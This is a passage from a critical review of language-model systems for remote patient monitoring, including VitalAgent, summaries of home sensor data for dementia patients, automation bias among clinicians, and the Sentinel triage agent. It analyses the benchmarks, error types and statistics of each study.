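Other systems do let software cancel alerts, and most use specialised neural networks without a language model. They filter alerts from implanted loop recorders, small devices under the skin that monitor heart rhythm for months or years. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* reports that such filters removed 41.6% to 72.6% of false alerts while keeping 95.6% to 99.4% of the true ones for fibrillation and similar rhythms. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes a test on 1,500 episodes in which one filter raised the share of fibrillation alerts that were correct from 53.9% to 74.5%.

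An implanted device avoids some of the noise that a loose patch or watch picks up, so these filters may do worse on wearables. They are still a demanding comparison for a language model, because they reduce the number of alerts and researchers have measured how many true alerts they remove.

*Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) proposes a way to include a language model in a system that can suppress alerts. The software labels each piece of information as a device measurement, a patient's report, an entry in the medical record or a value that a language model inferred. The parts that decide whether to suppress an alert can't use an inferred value unless a person has confirmed it. For example, if a model wrongly inferred that a patient was exercising, the software could not use this to dismiss a fast heart rate.

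In a simulation, VitalAgent suppressed 82 of 98 false alerts. It used fixed rules to make these decisions, so the result doesn't measure a language model's judgement. The simulation included only false alerts, so software that suppressed every alert would have scored 100%. It therefore couldn't test Misro and colleagues' claim that their design prevents a hallucination from hiding a real emergency. Even if the claim is correct, a fixed rule could still suppress a true alert.

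### Questions about the recordings

VitalAgent also answers questions from the person wearing the device. A planner, which is the same language model with a different prompt, chooses from 29 tools that measure heart rate, assess signal quality, retrieve past alerts or look up medical information. The tools do the calculations, and the model uses their results to write an answer.

To test VitalAgent, Zhu and colleagues built VitalBench, a benchmark of 1,862 questions about ECG and pulse recordings from four public collections. VitalAgent correctly answered 86.0% of the test questions about the current window, which lasts from 30 seconds to five minutes. On questions about longer periods, such as how often fibrillation occurred, its accuracy fell to 55.7%. Among these, it got 74% of the yes-or-no questions right, but only 44% of those that asked for a number or a choice from a list.

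In 75.4% of the failures, the tools ran successfully but the final answer was wrong. The most common of these errors concerned stress over a longer period (122 cases) and the highest heart rate (53 cases). A nurse who asked for a patient's highest heart rate overnight might therefore get a real measurement from the right patient that wasn't the highest, which would be hard to notice without checking the recording. Written summaries of monitoring data also depend on combining many readings correctly.

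Some of the stress errors may come from the benchmark. For several questions about longer periods, the reference answer covers the whole recording or study session, even if the question concerns only part of it, so a system could analyse the right period and still be marked wrong. But the reference answers vary little within each collection, so a system could also score well by learning the usual answer.

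Choosing suitable tools clearly matters, since accuracy fell to 70.1% for the current window and 34.2% for longer periods when Zhu and colleagues replaced the planner with random selection. But random selection is a weak baseline. The questions follow fixed templates, with the same wording in the development and test sets, so ordinary software could match each template to the right tool. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such a program might do about as well and that their results don't show a language model is necessary. A nurse's own questions would be a better test because their wording is harder to predict.

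### Checking the evidence and planning again

Before VitalAgent writes an answer, it checks that every step of the plan returned a result, that each tool ran without an error, that the output contains the required information and that the results don't contradict each other. If a check fails, the planner makes a new plan using the original question, the failed plan and a list of the problems. For example, if the first plan used an ECG tool on a pulse recording, the second could use a pulse tool.

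Validation and replanning made little difference on the ordinary test questions. Only 0.4% of questions needed a second plan, and removing either safeguard changed accuracy by less than 1.3 percentage points. For questions about longer periods, accuracy was slightly higher without them. These safeguards can't correct most of VitalAgent's mistakes, because most happen after the tools have returned usable results.

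Zhu and colleagues tested whether the safeguards help when tools fail. On 240 questions about the current window, they let each tool run normally and then replaced some of the results with an error message. When 30% of the important tool calls failed, accuracy was 0.78 with validation and replanning and 0.71 without validation. The difference is about 17 questions, which is worthwhile if tools often fail in practice.

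Every injected failure came with an error message, which made it easy to detect. A loose electrode may produce a believable but incorrect heart rate. The tool would still report success and fill in every required field, so VitalAgent would detect the problem only if another tool's result contradicted it. The experiment did not test such faults because Zhu and colleagues left the recordings unchanged.

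## Written summaries of dementia patients monitored at home

A daily summary doesn't answer a specific question, so its reader relies on the language model to pick out what matters. A nurse who asks VitalAgent for a patient's highest heart rate, by contrast, knows what the answer should contain. Shukla and colleagues tested how well models select the important information from records of people with dementia, who may be unable to tell anyone that they felt ill the day before.

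### The homes and the sensors

The records come from TIHM-1.5, part of a British project called Technology Integrated Health Management. *TIHM* (Palermo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes 56 people over the age of 70 who took part for about 50 days each, or 2,803 days in total. Motion and door sensors recorded movement around the home, and 17 people had a mat under the mattress that recorded sleep, heart rate and breathing. The participants measured their own blood pressure, pulse, temperature and weight about once a day, though some skipped days. Software without a language model raised an alert when a reading crossed a limit or the movement data suggested agitation. Staff then contacted the household to check whether something had happened.

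Motion sensors don't identify who is moving. Forty-one of the 56 people in the TIHM records lived with a partner, so a summary that puts a woman in the kitchen at 3 am may describe her husband. Data can also go missing. On 14 June 2019, a server failure caused a large drop in recorded movement, which a model might describe as a quiet day. *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection*, which reused the records in 2026, could include only 13 of the 56 people because the others had no valid stretches of data for its method.

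### From readings to events

Shukla and colleagues set aside 100 days for the test, each from one patient. They scored the summary of each day in four steps:

1. Software compares the vital signs with fixed ranges: a heart rate of 50 to 90 beats per minute, a systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) of 90 to 140 mmHg, a diastolic pressure of 60 to 90 mmHg and a temperature of 35.0 to 37.5°C. Any vital sign outside its range creates an abnormal event.
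2. If the vital sign stays outside its range for at least 30 minutes, the software also creates a duration event.
3. The language model writes its summary without seeing this list of events.
4. The software looks for each event in the summary. It counts an event as mentioned if the text names the right vital sign and calls it abnormal, for example with the words "high blood pressure".

Here, recall (sensitivity) is the share of these events that the summary mentions. If a patient had a systolic pressure of 177 and a pulse of 95, and the summary mentioned only the high blood pressure, its recall would be 50%. Coverage, a separate score, is the share of the available types of measurement that the summary mentions, whether the readings are normal or abnormal.

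Shukla and colleagues don't report how often the summaries contained hallucinations, so the benchmark measures omissions and leaves the rate of invented events unknown.

### What the models left out

The models received the day's data in one of three formats. Some got the raw readings as text, and others got statistics, such as the average and maximum, with flags marking abnormal values. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got plots with the limits drawn on them.

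The last three columns of the table contain conventional scores. SummaC and AlignScore are programs that estimate how well a source supports a text, and GPT-4o mini rated clarity from 1 to 5.

| Input | Model | Abnormal events recalled | Duration events recalled | Coverage | SummaC | AlignScore | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 46.4% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 3.27 |
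| Raw text | Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 41.4% | 0.57 | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| Raw text | Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 0% | 31.5% | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.70 |
| Raw text | Gemma-3-27B | 2.1% | 0% | 15.6% | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 0% | 99.3% | 0.44 | 0.23 | 3.38 |
| Statistics | Llama-3-8B | 33.3% | 40% | 94.2% | 0.64 | 0.28 | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-12B | 27.1% | 20% | 56.6% | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
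| Statistics | Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 60% | 15.6% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 1.79 |
| Plots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.38 | 0.16 | 2.71 |

Even the best system left out more than half of the abnormal events. The results with statistics are the most surprising, because the input already flagged the abnormal values, and a short program that copied every flag into a sentence would have missed none of the events.

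Clarity had little relation to recall. Llama-3-8B scored 4.00 for clarity with both raw readings and statistics, although it mentioned no abnormal events with raw readings and a third of them with statistics. Gemini mentioned the most events but had the lowest AlignScore. Metrics like SummaC and AlignScore measure how well a summary's sentences match the source, so a summary that accurately describes a good night's sleep can score well even if it omits a dangerous blood pressure reading.

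The benchmark doesn't show that plots are better than text. Gemini, the only model that received plots, is much larger than the others, and its prompt required it to write that a vital sign "was Abnormally High", the kind of phrase the scoring software detects. The prompt for raw readings neither listed the limits nor asked for such wording. A summary that gave a systolic pressure of 177 without calling it high would have received no credit, so the zeros probably exaggerate how much the models left out.

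The test also seems to contain few events. Every duration score is a multiple of 20%, which suggests there were only five duration events. This is plausible because most participants took their blood pressure once a day, and a single reading can't show that it stayed high for half an hour. Even if Gemini found all five, its true recall could be as low as 48%. Several other scores look like fractions of 48 abnormal events. If they are, Gemini's lead over Gemma-3-27B is about four events and could be due to chance. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

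### Omission, invention and wrong timing

Shukla and colleagues give two examples of bad summaries. On one day, a patient's systolic pressure was 177, but the summary stated that "Blood pressure remained within normal limits." On another, a patient's pressure reached 188 at 14:36 and was still 178 at 17:55, but the summary reported a peak of 150 between 13:00 and 13:30. The matching rule would still count this second event as found because the summary described the blood pressure as high. A model's recall can therefore be better than its accuracy.

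The next example is invented. Mrs Hall, who is 84 and has dementia, had a pulse of 68, 66, 70 and 67 from Monday to Thursday, then 104, 107 and 103 from Friday to Sunday. On those last three nights she also went to the bathroom five times instead of once. On Monday morning, her nurse reads this:

> Mrs Hall had a settled week. Her pulse averaged 84, within the normal range, and her blood pressure was steady. She slept about seven hours a night and kept to her usual morning routine in the kitchen.

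Every statement in the summary may be correct apart from the word "settled", but the average hides three days of fast pulse. Mrs Hall may have a urinary infection, a common reason for people with dementia to end up in hospital, and the summary gives the nurse no reason to phone her. The benchmark would count a fast pulse on each of the three days as an event, but it scores each day separately, so it can't test whether a model recognises that the problem has lasted since Friday.

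An omission like this is the hardest error to notice without the raw data. The nurse might notice if a summary left out pulse entirely, especially if every summary had the same headings, but this one does mention pulse. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted notes from medical appointments, also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

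If a summary invented an alarming event, such as a fall, a nurse would call and discover the error, as with any other false alert, but an invented good night's sleep would prompt no call. Readers would notice wrong timing only if it conflicted with something they already knew. Suppose the patient whose pressure reached 188 takes her blood pressure tablet at 14:00. The summary suggests that her pressure was slightly high before the tablet and then settled, but the readings show that it was very high for hours afterwards. A doctor who trusted the summary might leave the dose unchanged.

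### The limits of a rule as a reference standard

The TIHM project's software raised a systolic pressure alert only below 80 or above 190, so neither of the two real patients would have triggered a blood pressure alert, assuming their diastolic pressures were within limits. A limit of 140 may suit decisions about long-term treatment, but a team that phones people about their readings needs a higher one. For heart rate, the benchmark can also be less strict than TIHM, since it treats a pulse of 52 as normal and TIHM would have raised an alert.

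The benchmark also uses fixed ranges, so it has the same weakness as REMONI. A patient whose systolic pressure is 145 on most days would have an abnormal event in almost every summary, while a rise in Mrs Hall's pulse from 67 to 88 would create none. A summary could therefore have perfect recall and still be poor.

Shukla and colleagues' rules for creating events also omit behaviour. They cover only vital signs, even though the paper calls failing to report that a patient stayed in bed for an abnormally long time a "catastrophic failure". The TIHM records do include alerts that staff confirmed by contacting the household, including episodes of agitation. These alerts would be closer to a clinical judgement than the rule-based events. But staff contacted people about alerts, so a clinician would still need to review days without one before anybody could treat them as uneventful.

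### Summaries for a family

Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, studied summaries written for relatives instead of clinicians. They showed sample summaries to 12 relatives and two older adults, then sent daily summaries to one family for three months.

Most of the relatives wanted as much information as possible, although one suggested a single line at the top for busy days. One relative asked for exact heart rates, another for nap times, and a third for the time her grandmother got home from church. They also wanted to know how the patient was and why something had happened, as well as what the patient had done.

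Relatives questioned the summaries. When a sample mentioned that the Wi-Fi had disconnected, one granddaughter asked whether the person or the device was at fault. Another said that a busy morning would be unusual for her own grandmother, who is most active after lunch. Li and colleagues named the source of a statement, such as the watch, instead of giving a confidence percentage, because earlier research suggested that this builds trust better. Relatives could then combine the source with what they knew about the person's habits.

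The longer study involved an 81-year-old woman without dementia, who lived alone with her dog, and her son, who lived 20 minutes away. She wore a smartwatch and had 33 sensors in her apartment, and GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries. Her son mainly wanted to know that she was "up and alive". She had about an hour to read each summary and delete anything she didn't want him to see, and she deleted ten sentences in all.

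One early summary described a woman as "mostly sedentary" and mentioned light activity in the kitchen. When she reviewed it with the researchers, she found no factual errors but felt that it made her look as if she did nothing all day. She walked her dog three times a day, but the home sensors recorded only indoor activity. The model mentioned the kitchen because it had many sensors. Li and colleagues told the model to mention when she left the apartment, and gave it her averages for the past 30 days for comparison with each day's step count.

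On a day when she was ill, the summary called her "restful" because she had hardly moved. She messaged her son that she had a fever and couldn't stop coughing, which corrected the impression, but someone with dementia might not remember the day well enough to do the same.

When Li and colleagues asked the model to connect the sensor readings with the woman's usual routine, it also invented an afternoon nap on a day when she was at the doctor's. They think it combined some recorded movement with her habit of napping at that time. They changed the prompt to tell the model to hedge when the evidence was ambiguous and cite any missing or conflicting readings. She said soon afterwards that the activity data seemed more accurate, but nobody counted errors before and after the change. The new prompt also told the model to keep naming a routine activity when the sensors contradicted it, so a son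 who reads the summary quickly may remember the nap without the caveat.

When the son read in a summary that his mother's heart rate had dropped to 54 at 4 am, he assumed she had been asleep and wasn't worried, but she feared that such remarks would alarm him. By the end, he said the AI's phrasing could sound alarming but he was used to it. This may be good judgement, but he might also discount a warning that deserved his attention. He also valued the reassuring lines, including one that she "appeared to be in good health", which a watch and motion sensors can't establish.

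The study involved only one healthy, independent woman and her relaxed son, so it can't show how common these problems are. The kitchen summary would have passed a check of each sentence's accuracy, so that check alone isn't enough.

### Can clinicians catch the errors?

A common safeguard is to have a clinician review the model's output. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a nurse reading a summary of a dementia patient's week at home can't check it against memory, as a doctor can when editing a note about their own appointment with a patient.

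Physician review was less effective for drafted replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the AI drafts that contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial to measure automation bias directly, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians given unchanged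 recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the physicians did equally well on those, the errors lowered their scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation and then independently got the diagnosis wrong would lower the score in the same way.

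Automation bias can occur without a fluent explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment without a language model in which radiologists saw only a suggested category for each mammogram. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and less experienced radiologists did worse. The review describes it as plausible that fluent text strengthens the bias, but reports no studies that tested this directly.

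Some evidence from routine care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that physicians weren't adopting its text wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would do with a wrong assessment.

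### What links to the source can repair

Designers often propose attaching a link to each sentence so that the reader can check it. The best evidence on how such links affect doctors comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered written questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They also judged whether each citation supported the answer.

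With the system, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Problems arose when the physician was right and the model was wrong, particularly if she judged that at least one citation supported the model's answer. She then kept her own answer in only 8 of 23 cases (35%), compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when she judged that none did.

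The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after reading the model's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated its sources more generously. Still, physicians clearly could end up with a wrong answer even when its source looked supportive.

In home monitoring, the links would lead to a patient's readings instead of medical literature, and readings are easier to check than textbook passages. A link from the claim about a peak of 150 would show the doctor a reading of 188 at a different time. A link from "Blood pressure remained within normal limits" would show the reading of 177, but a busy nurse would have little reason to open it after reading such a reassuring sentence.

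The invented nap is harder to catch with a link, because the link might open real motion readings from that afternoon that seem to confirm the woman was at home. A link also can't show that the movement was her husband's or that the cuff was too loose. And if the summary leaves out Mrs Hall's fast pulse, there is no sentence about it to attach a link to.

A check for omissions has to start from the data. The software that creates the benchmark's events could run before a summary goes out and add any event the model left out. This would catch the 177 and Mrs Hall's pulse of 104. It wouldn't catch a rise from 67 to 88 unless the software also compared readings with her usual level. With limits as strict as the benchmark's, it would add so many events that the summary became another list of alerts. A plot of the week beside the text would be simpler, because the nurse could see the three high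 points at the end.

None of these experiments used monitoring summaries, so it isn't known how many omissions a nurse would find with such a plot. Researchers could measure this by removing known events from real summaries, giving the plots to half of a group of nurses, and counting how many of the missing events each half reported.

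## Sentinel, an agent that ranks home readings by urgency

Sentinel rates the urgency of one home reading at a time. If an agent rates a reading as harmless, nobody may look at it, whereas a nurse who gets a poor summary can still open the readings behind it. Kim and colleagues developed Sentinel at AnsibleHealth, an American company that cares for people with several long-term illnesses, and tested it on 500 past readings from 340 patients.

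The readings come from blood pressure cuffs, pulse oximeters and scales. Sentinel receives no video and no continuous signal, so it can't detect a fall or an irregular rhythm on an ECG. It runs only when a reading arrives, so a patient who stops sending readings would not trigger it.

### From the reading to the rating

The agent is Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026. It can use 21 software tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to data and other programs. Most of each patient's record comes from health information exchanges, the networks through which American hospitals and clinics share patient data. AnsibleHealth therefore needs no separate connection to each hospital's software, but the agent can't see records from clinics that don't take part.

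In every test run, the agent fetched the patient's personal details, diagnoses, medicines, past appointments and admissions, and earlier readings. It then decided whether to look further, and opened clinical notes in 54% of runs and summaries from the exchanges in 29%. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls for readings it rated as emergencies and 8.7 for those it rated as harmless. Kim and colleagues interpret this as proper diligence in serious cases. But opening more of the record could also have made the agent more likely to rate a reading as urgent, since it had more chances to find something alarming.

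The agent then writes its reasons and chooses one of four levels:

- emergency
- urgent
- monitor, for a reading that someone should review, though not the same day
- not an issue

Kim and colleagues call the top two levels "actionable". The instructions require the agent to choose "emergency" if an immediate risk to the patient is uncertain but possible.

### A weight of 72.05 kg

One published case began with a weight reading of 72.05 kg from an 87-year-old woman. The reading is uninformative on its own, and most of the clinicians who rated it chose "not an issue".

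The agent made 12 tool calls in 85 seconds. It found that the woman had been in hospital twice recently and had gone home the day before. She took a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid, and her record mentioned swelling and breathlessness when lying flat. She usually weighed between 66.75 and 68.8 kg. On the same day, her oxygen saturation was 90%, below its usual range of 92% to 96%, and her systolic blood pressure was 135, after recent readings between 89 and 119.

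The agent concluded from this that she was retaining fluid quickly and rated the reading "urgent". It considered "emergency" but rejected it because she was exercising without trouble and the change had taken days rather than hours. Two physicians later reviewed the case, and one agreed with "urgent" while the other chose "emergency".

The agent calculated her weight gain over about two days as 11.6 to 13.1 pounds (5.3 to 5.9 kg), measured from the lowest weight in her usual range. Measured from the highest, the gain is at least 3.25 kg. A doctor would probably worry about either figure, but a nurse who reads only the agent's explanation sees the more alarming one.

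Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel with a set of fixed thresholds, one of which flags anybody whose weight is more than 2 kg from their median over the past 30 days. That rule should have caught this patient too. The case is therefore good evidence that the agent can find what a quick human review overlooks, but weaker evidence that finding it requires a language model.

She was also exercising when she sent the reading, as were the patients in two of the other four published cases. Oxygen and blood pressure often change during exercise, so a programme whose patients take readings at rest after breakfast may get different results.

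### Five runs of the same reading

Kim and colleagues ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings to measure how much its ratings vary between runs. It gave 83 of the readings the same rating all five times.

Sentinel's runs had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85. This statistic measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Given how often Sentinel used each level, a kappa of 0.85 implies that two runs on the same reading disagreed about one time in 12.

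That average doesn't show how consistent the ratings were for the readings that matter most, because more than half of the ratings were "not an issue" and those were very consistent. The kappa for "urgent" was only 0.62. If one run rated a reading as urgent, a second run would have agreed about 65% of the time. For "emergency", the figure is about 80%, but only 18 of the 500 runs gave that rating, so it comes from a handful of readings. A patient with a borderline reading might get a call that day or wait, depending on which run the clinic used.

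Sentinel was more consistent than three of the six clinicians who also rated some readings repeatedly, according to figures from Kim and colleagues, although they write that it was more consistent than most. Those three clinicians gave the same rating again for 55%, 60% and 70% of readings, and the other three did so for 85%, 90% and 95%. Even this comparison is rough, because the clinicians and the agent repeated different sets of readings.

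Disagreement between Sentinel's runs could help show which of its ratings are unreliable. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* tested a different agent, one that diagnoses patients from hospital records, and found that agreement between repeated runs was the best signal of a correct diagnosis. In the half of cases where the runs were most consistent, 98.9% of diagnoses were correct, compared with 90% overall. A clinic could run Sentinel three times on each reading and send the nurse any reading on which the runs disagreed. This would triple the cost of running the model, and it wouldn't help with readings that Sentinel gets wrong every time.

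### What the clinic gains and loses by replacing rules

Three physicians and three nurse practitioners supplied the reference standard. Three of the six rated each reading, and the majority rating counted as correct. On 33 of the 500 readings, all three chose different levels, so Kim and colleagues excluded those and scored Sentinel on the other 467. By majority rating, 104 of these were actionable.

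| System | Actionable readings found | False alerts | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 92 of 104 (88.5%) | 52 | 85.7% | 63.9% |
| Fixed threshold | 102 of 104 (98.1%) | 148 | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| Adaptive rule | 19 of 104 (18.3%) | 22 | 93.9% | 46.3% |

The fixed threshold combined many limits. A reading counted as urgent if, for example, systolic pressure was above 140 or below 100, weight had risen by more than 1 kg in a day, or oxygen saturation was below 94% in someone without chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

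Instead of using fixed ranges as REMONI does, the adaptive rule compared each reading with the patient's own average over the past 30 days. It missed 85 of the 104 actionable readings. If a patient's blood pressure is dangerously high every day, another dangerous reading is close to their average and looks normal. The rule also rated every reading as "not an issue" until a patient had sent at least ten, which would leave patients unprotected in their first days of monitoring.

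Compared with the fixed threshold, Sentinel produced 96 fewer false alerts but missed ten more actionable readings. The fixed threshold also flagged all 24 emergencies. It labeled them "urgent" instead of "emergency", so a nurse would still have received them. Kim and colleagues write that rules miss the most serious readings "entirely", but this is true only of the label.

The better system for patients depends on how many alerts the staff can answer. If they answer every one, the fixed threshold leads them to ten more patients who need attention. If they have time for only 144 alerts, the number Sentinel raised, they would reach 92 of the 104 actionable readings with Sentinel, but only about 59 by working through the fixed threshold's 250 alerts in no particular order. Sentinel's advantage is therefore largest in understaffed programmes, where alarm fatigue is also most likely.

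*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* reports a similar trade-off for text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. No AI tool or combination in that study reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity. Sentinel passed 80% on both, though on a different task. Per 1,000 messages, a high-recall screen missed 12 hazards and raised 729 alerts. Sending a clinician every message that two or more tools flagged cut the missed hazards to five but raised 878 alerts, about 21 extra alerts for each extra hazard found. Moving from Sentinel to the fixed threshold adds about 11 alerts for each extra actionable reading found.

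A clinic could keep the fixed threshold and use Sentinel to rank the alerts. At least 90 of the threshold's 102 true alerts would be near the top of the list, and the nurse would review the rest later in the day instead of never seeing them. Sentinel would also have to process only about half of the readings.

The fixed threshold is a weak baseline, however. It flagged 55.8% of the 500 readings, while the thresholds in BEAT-HF flagged 8.4% of readings. Sentinel's patients may have been sicker, but a rule that flags a reading for crossing any one of about two dozen limits will produce many false alerts in any population. A conventional statistical model trained on the same records would be a harder test of whether the language model is worth its cost.

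### Where the agent and the clinicians differed

The totals in the paper determine how many readings fell into each combination of ratings:

| Majority of clinicians | Sentinel: emergency | Sentinel: urgent | Sentinel: monitor | Sentinel: not an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (24) | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Urgent (80) | 23 | 45 | 10 | 2 |
| Monitor (121) | 8 | 35 | 53 | 25 |
| Not an issue (242) | 2 | 7 | 30 | 203 |

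Sentinel found 23 of the 24 emergencies (95.8%), though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. It rated the other emergency as urgent, so that patient would probably still have got a prompt call. The clinicians had called all 12 of the actionable readings it missed urgent, but Sentinel rated ten of them as "monitor" and two as "not an issue".

Only 23 of Sentinel's 56 emergency ratings (41%) matched the clinicians' majority rating. The clinicians had rated another 23 of these readings as urgent, and in the remaining ten cases they saw no need for action that day. Rating an urgent reading as an emergency matters little if a nurse phones both groups of patients the same morning, but it would matter a great deal if an emergency rating sent an ambulance.

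Sentinel chose the same level as the majority for 69.4% of readings. A program that answered "not an issue" every time would have scored 51.8%, so exact agreement is a poor measure when harmless readings are common.

### How far the reference standard can be trusted

The clinicians often disagreed. Pairs of clinicians chose the same urgency level for 59.7% of the readings they shared, and all three agreed on 42.8%. One reviewer rated 0.8% of readings as emergencies, while another rated 16.0% as emergencies.

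Sentinel agreed with individual clinicians 62.1% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other, which is a good result for a first version of such a system. Because the clinicians often disagreed, a different panel of three would have changed many of the "correct" answers and therefore the score. When Kim and colleagues used all 500 readings and took the most serious rating any reviewer gave as the correct answer, Sentinel's sensitivity for actionable readings fell from 88.5% to 80.0%, and its specificity rose to 92.0%.

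The clinicians also worked quickly, although they had no time limit. The physicians' median times ranged from 7 to 12 seconds per reading, and the nurse practitioners' from 24 to 28 seconds. They had 30-day charts, a list of diagnoses, hospital history, a year of clinical notes and summaries of recent calls. A glance at the chart may be enough for an ordinary reading, but seven seconds is too short to read a year of notes, and a quick look would miss a patient like the woman who had gained several kilograms after leaving hospital.

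Sentinel's median time was 94.5 seconds. Kim and colleagues say this isn't comparable with the clinicians' times, because the agent had to gather the record itself and the clinicians were given it. The clinicians might have been more careful if they had been on the phone with a patient, although AnsibleHealth did pass any reading that one of them rated urgent or emergency to its clinical team. All six clinicians are co-authors of the paper. They didn't see the agent's ratings while they worked, which removes the most obvious way their authorship could have affected the result.

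### Did Sentinel outperform every clinician?

Clinicians have an advantage when they are scored against a majority that includes their own vote. Kim and colleagues therefore scored each clinician against the other two people who had rated the same reading, using only readings on which those two agreed. They scored Sentinel against the same pairs. The table gives the clinician's result first and the agent's second.

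| Clinician | Emergencies found | Actionable readings found | Exactly the same level | Clinician's over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 7 and 9 of 9 | 25 and 27 of 30 | 74.0% and 78.6% | 16.2% |
| Physician 2 | 4 and 6 of 6 | 14 and 19 of 22 | 79.3% and 71.9% | 5.2% |
| Physician 3 | 4 and 5 of 5 | 16 and 23 of 26 | 78.4% and 77.1% | 10.5% |
| Nurse practitioner 1 | 4 and 5 of 6 | 16 and 28 of 30 | 66.5% and 73.3% | 20.5% |
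| Nurse practitioner 2 | 1 and 8 of 8 | 20 and 19 of 21 | 58.4% and 76.5% | 33.6% |
| Nurse practitioner 3 | 4 and 6 of 6 | 16 and 24 of 25 | 74.8% and 75.5% | 10.5% |

Sentinel was more sensitive than every clinician for emergencies but not for actionable readings, of which nurse practitioner 2 found 95%, compared with 90.9% for the agent over all the comparisons. Kim and colleagues write in their discussion that the agent exceeded every clinician's sensitivity for both, but their results section acknowledges the exception and adds that the same nurse practitioner had the highest rate of over-triage. Two of the physicians chose the exact level more often than Sentinel did, and four of the six clinicians over-triaged less often than Sentinel's 18.9%.

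Nurse practitioner 2 identified only one of the eight emergencies as an emergency but found 20 of the 21 actionable readings, and so must have rated at least six of the other seven emergencies as urgent. This clinician evidently reserved "emergency" for more extreme readings, and would still have called those patients.

In the pooled figures, Sentinel identified 39 of 40 emergencies (97.5%) and the clinicians identified 24 of 40 (60.0%). Only 24 readings in the study had an emergency majority, so some of them count more than once. Each clinician was compared with the other two, and only when those two agreed, so a unanimous emergency produced three hits and a two-to-one emergency produced one miss, for the clinician who disagreed. The totals imply eight unanimous emergencies, which account for the 24 hits, and 16 disputed ones, which account for the 16 misses. The clinicians' 60% is therefore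 another measure of how much they disagreed about emergencies.

Sentinel also rated 12.6% of all readings as emergencies, compared with 5.1% by majority vote, and a rater who uses a label more often will usually catch more of the cases. But this can't fully explain how many emergencies Sentinel caught, because one clinician rated 16.0% of readings as emergencies and no clinician found more than 80% of the emergencies. Sentinel seems to have been better at choosing which readings to rate as emergencies.

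Kim and colleagues also excluded the hardest readings from the comparison, those on which the two remaining reviewers disagreed. These made up 36% to 46% of each clinician's readings.

The researchers don't claim that Sentinel has better clinical judgement than the clinicians. They think it did well because it consulted the record for every reading, whereas the clinicians had the same kinds of information but used it unevenly. They also accept that rating isolated readings from prepared summaries is a different task from following a patient over time, and that this may account for part of the gap. The study supports the claim that Sentinel raises the alarm more reliably than a clinician who spends a few seconds on each reading, but it did not compare Sentinel with a nurse who knows the patient and can phone her.

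### Second opinions on 17 readings

Sentinel rated 105 readings higher than the majority did. Kim and colleagues asked two physicians to rate again the 17 readings that differed by at least two levels. The first physician chose Sentinel's level or a higher one for seven, and the second did so for 11. After discussing the cases, they agreed on Sentinel's level or a higher one for 11 readings and on a level between the majority's and Sentinel's for the other six.

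Kim and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 was a true case of over-triage, but the physicians still thought Sentinel had rated the urgency of the six intermediate readings too high. It is fairer to say that the physicians fully supported Sentinel on about two-thirds of its most extreme disagreements, which is still impressive.

The physicians could read Sentinel's full reasoning and the original clinicians' ratings before they decided. This exposed them to automation bias, as in the Pakistani trial with ChatGPT. They could also tell that in every case the agent had rated the reading much higher than the panel. Kim and colleagues could have avoided both problems by hiding the reasoning and mixing in readings that Sentinel had rated too low or the same as the panel.

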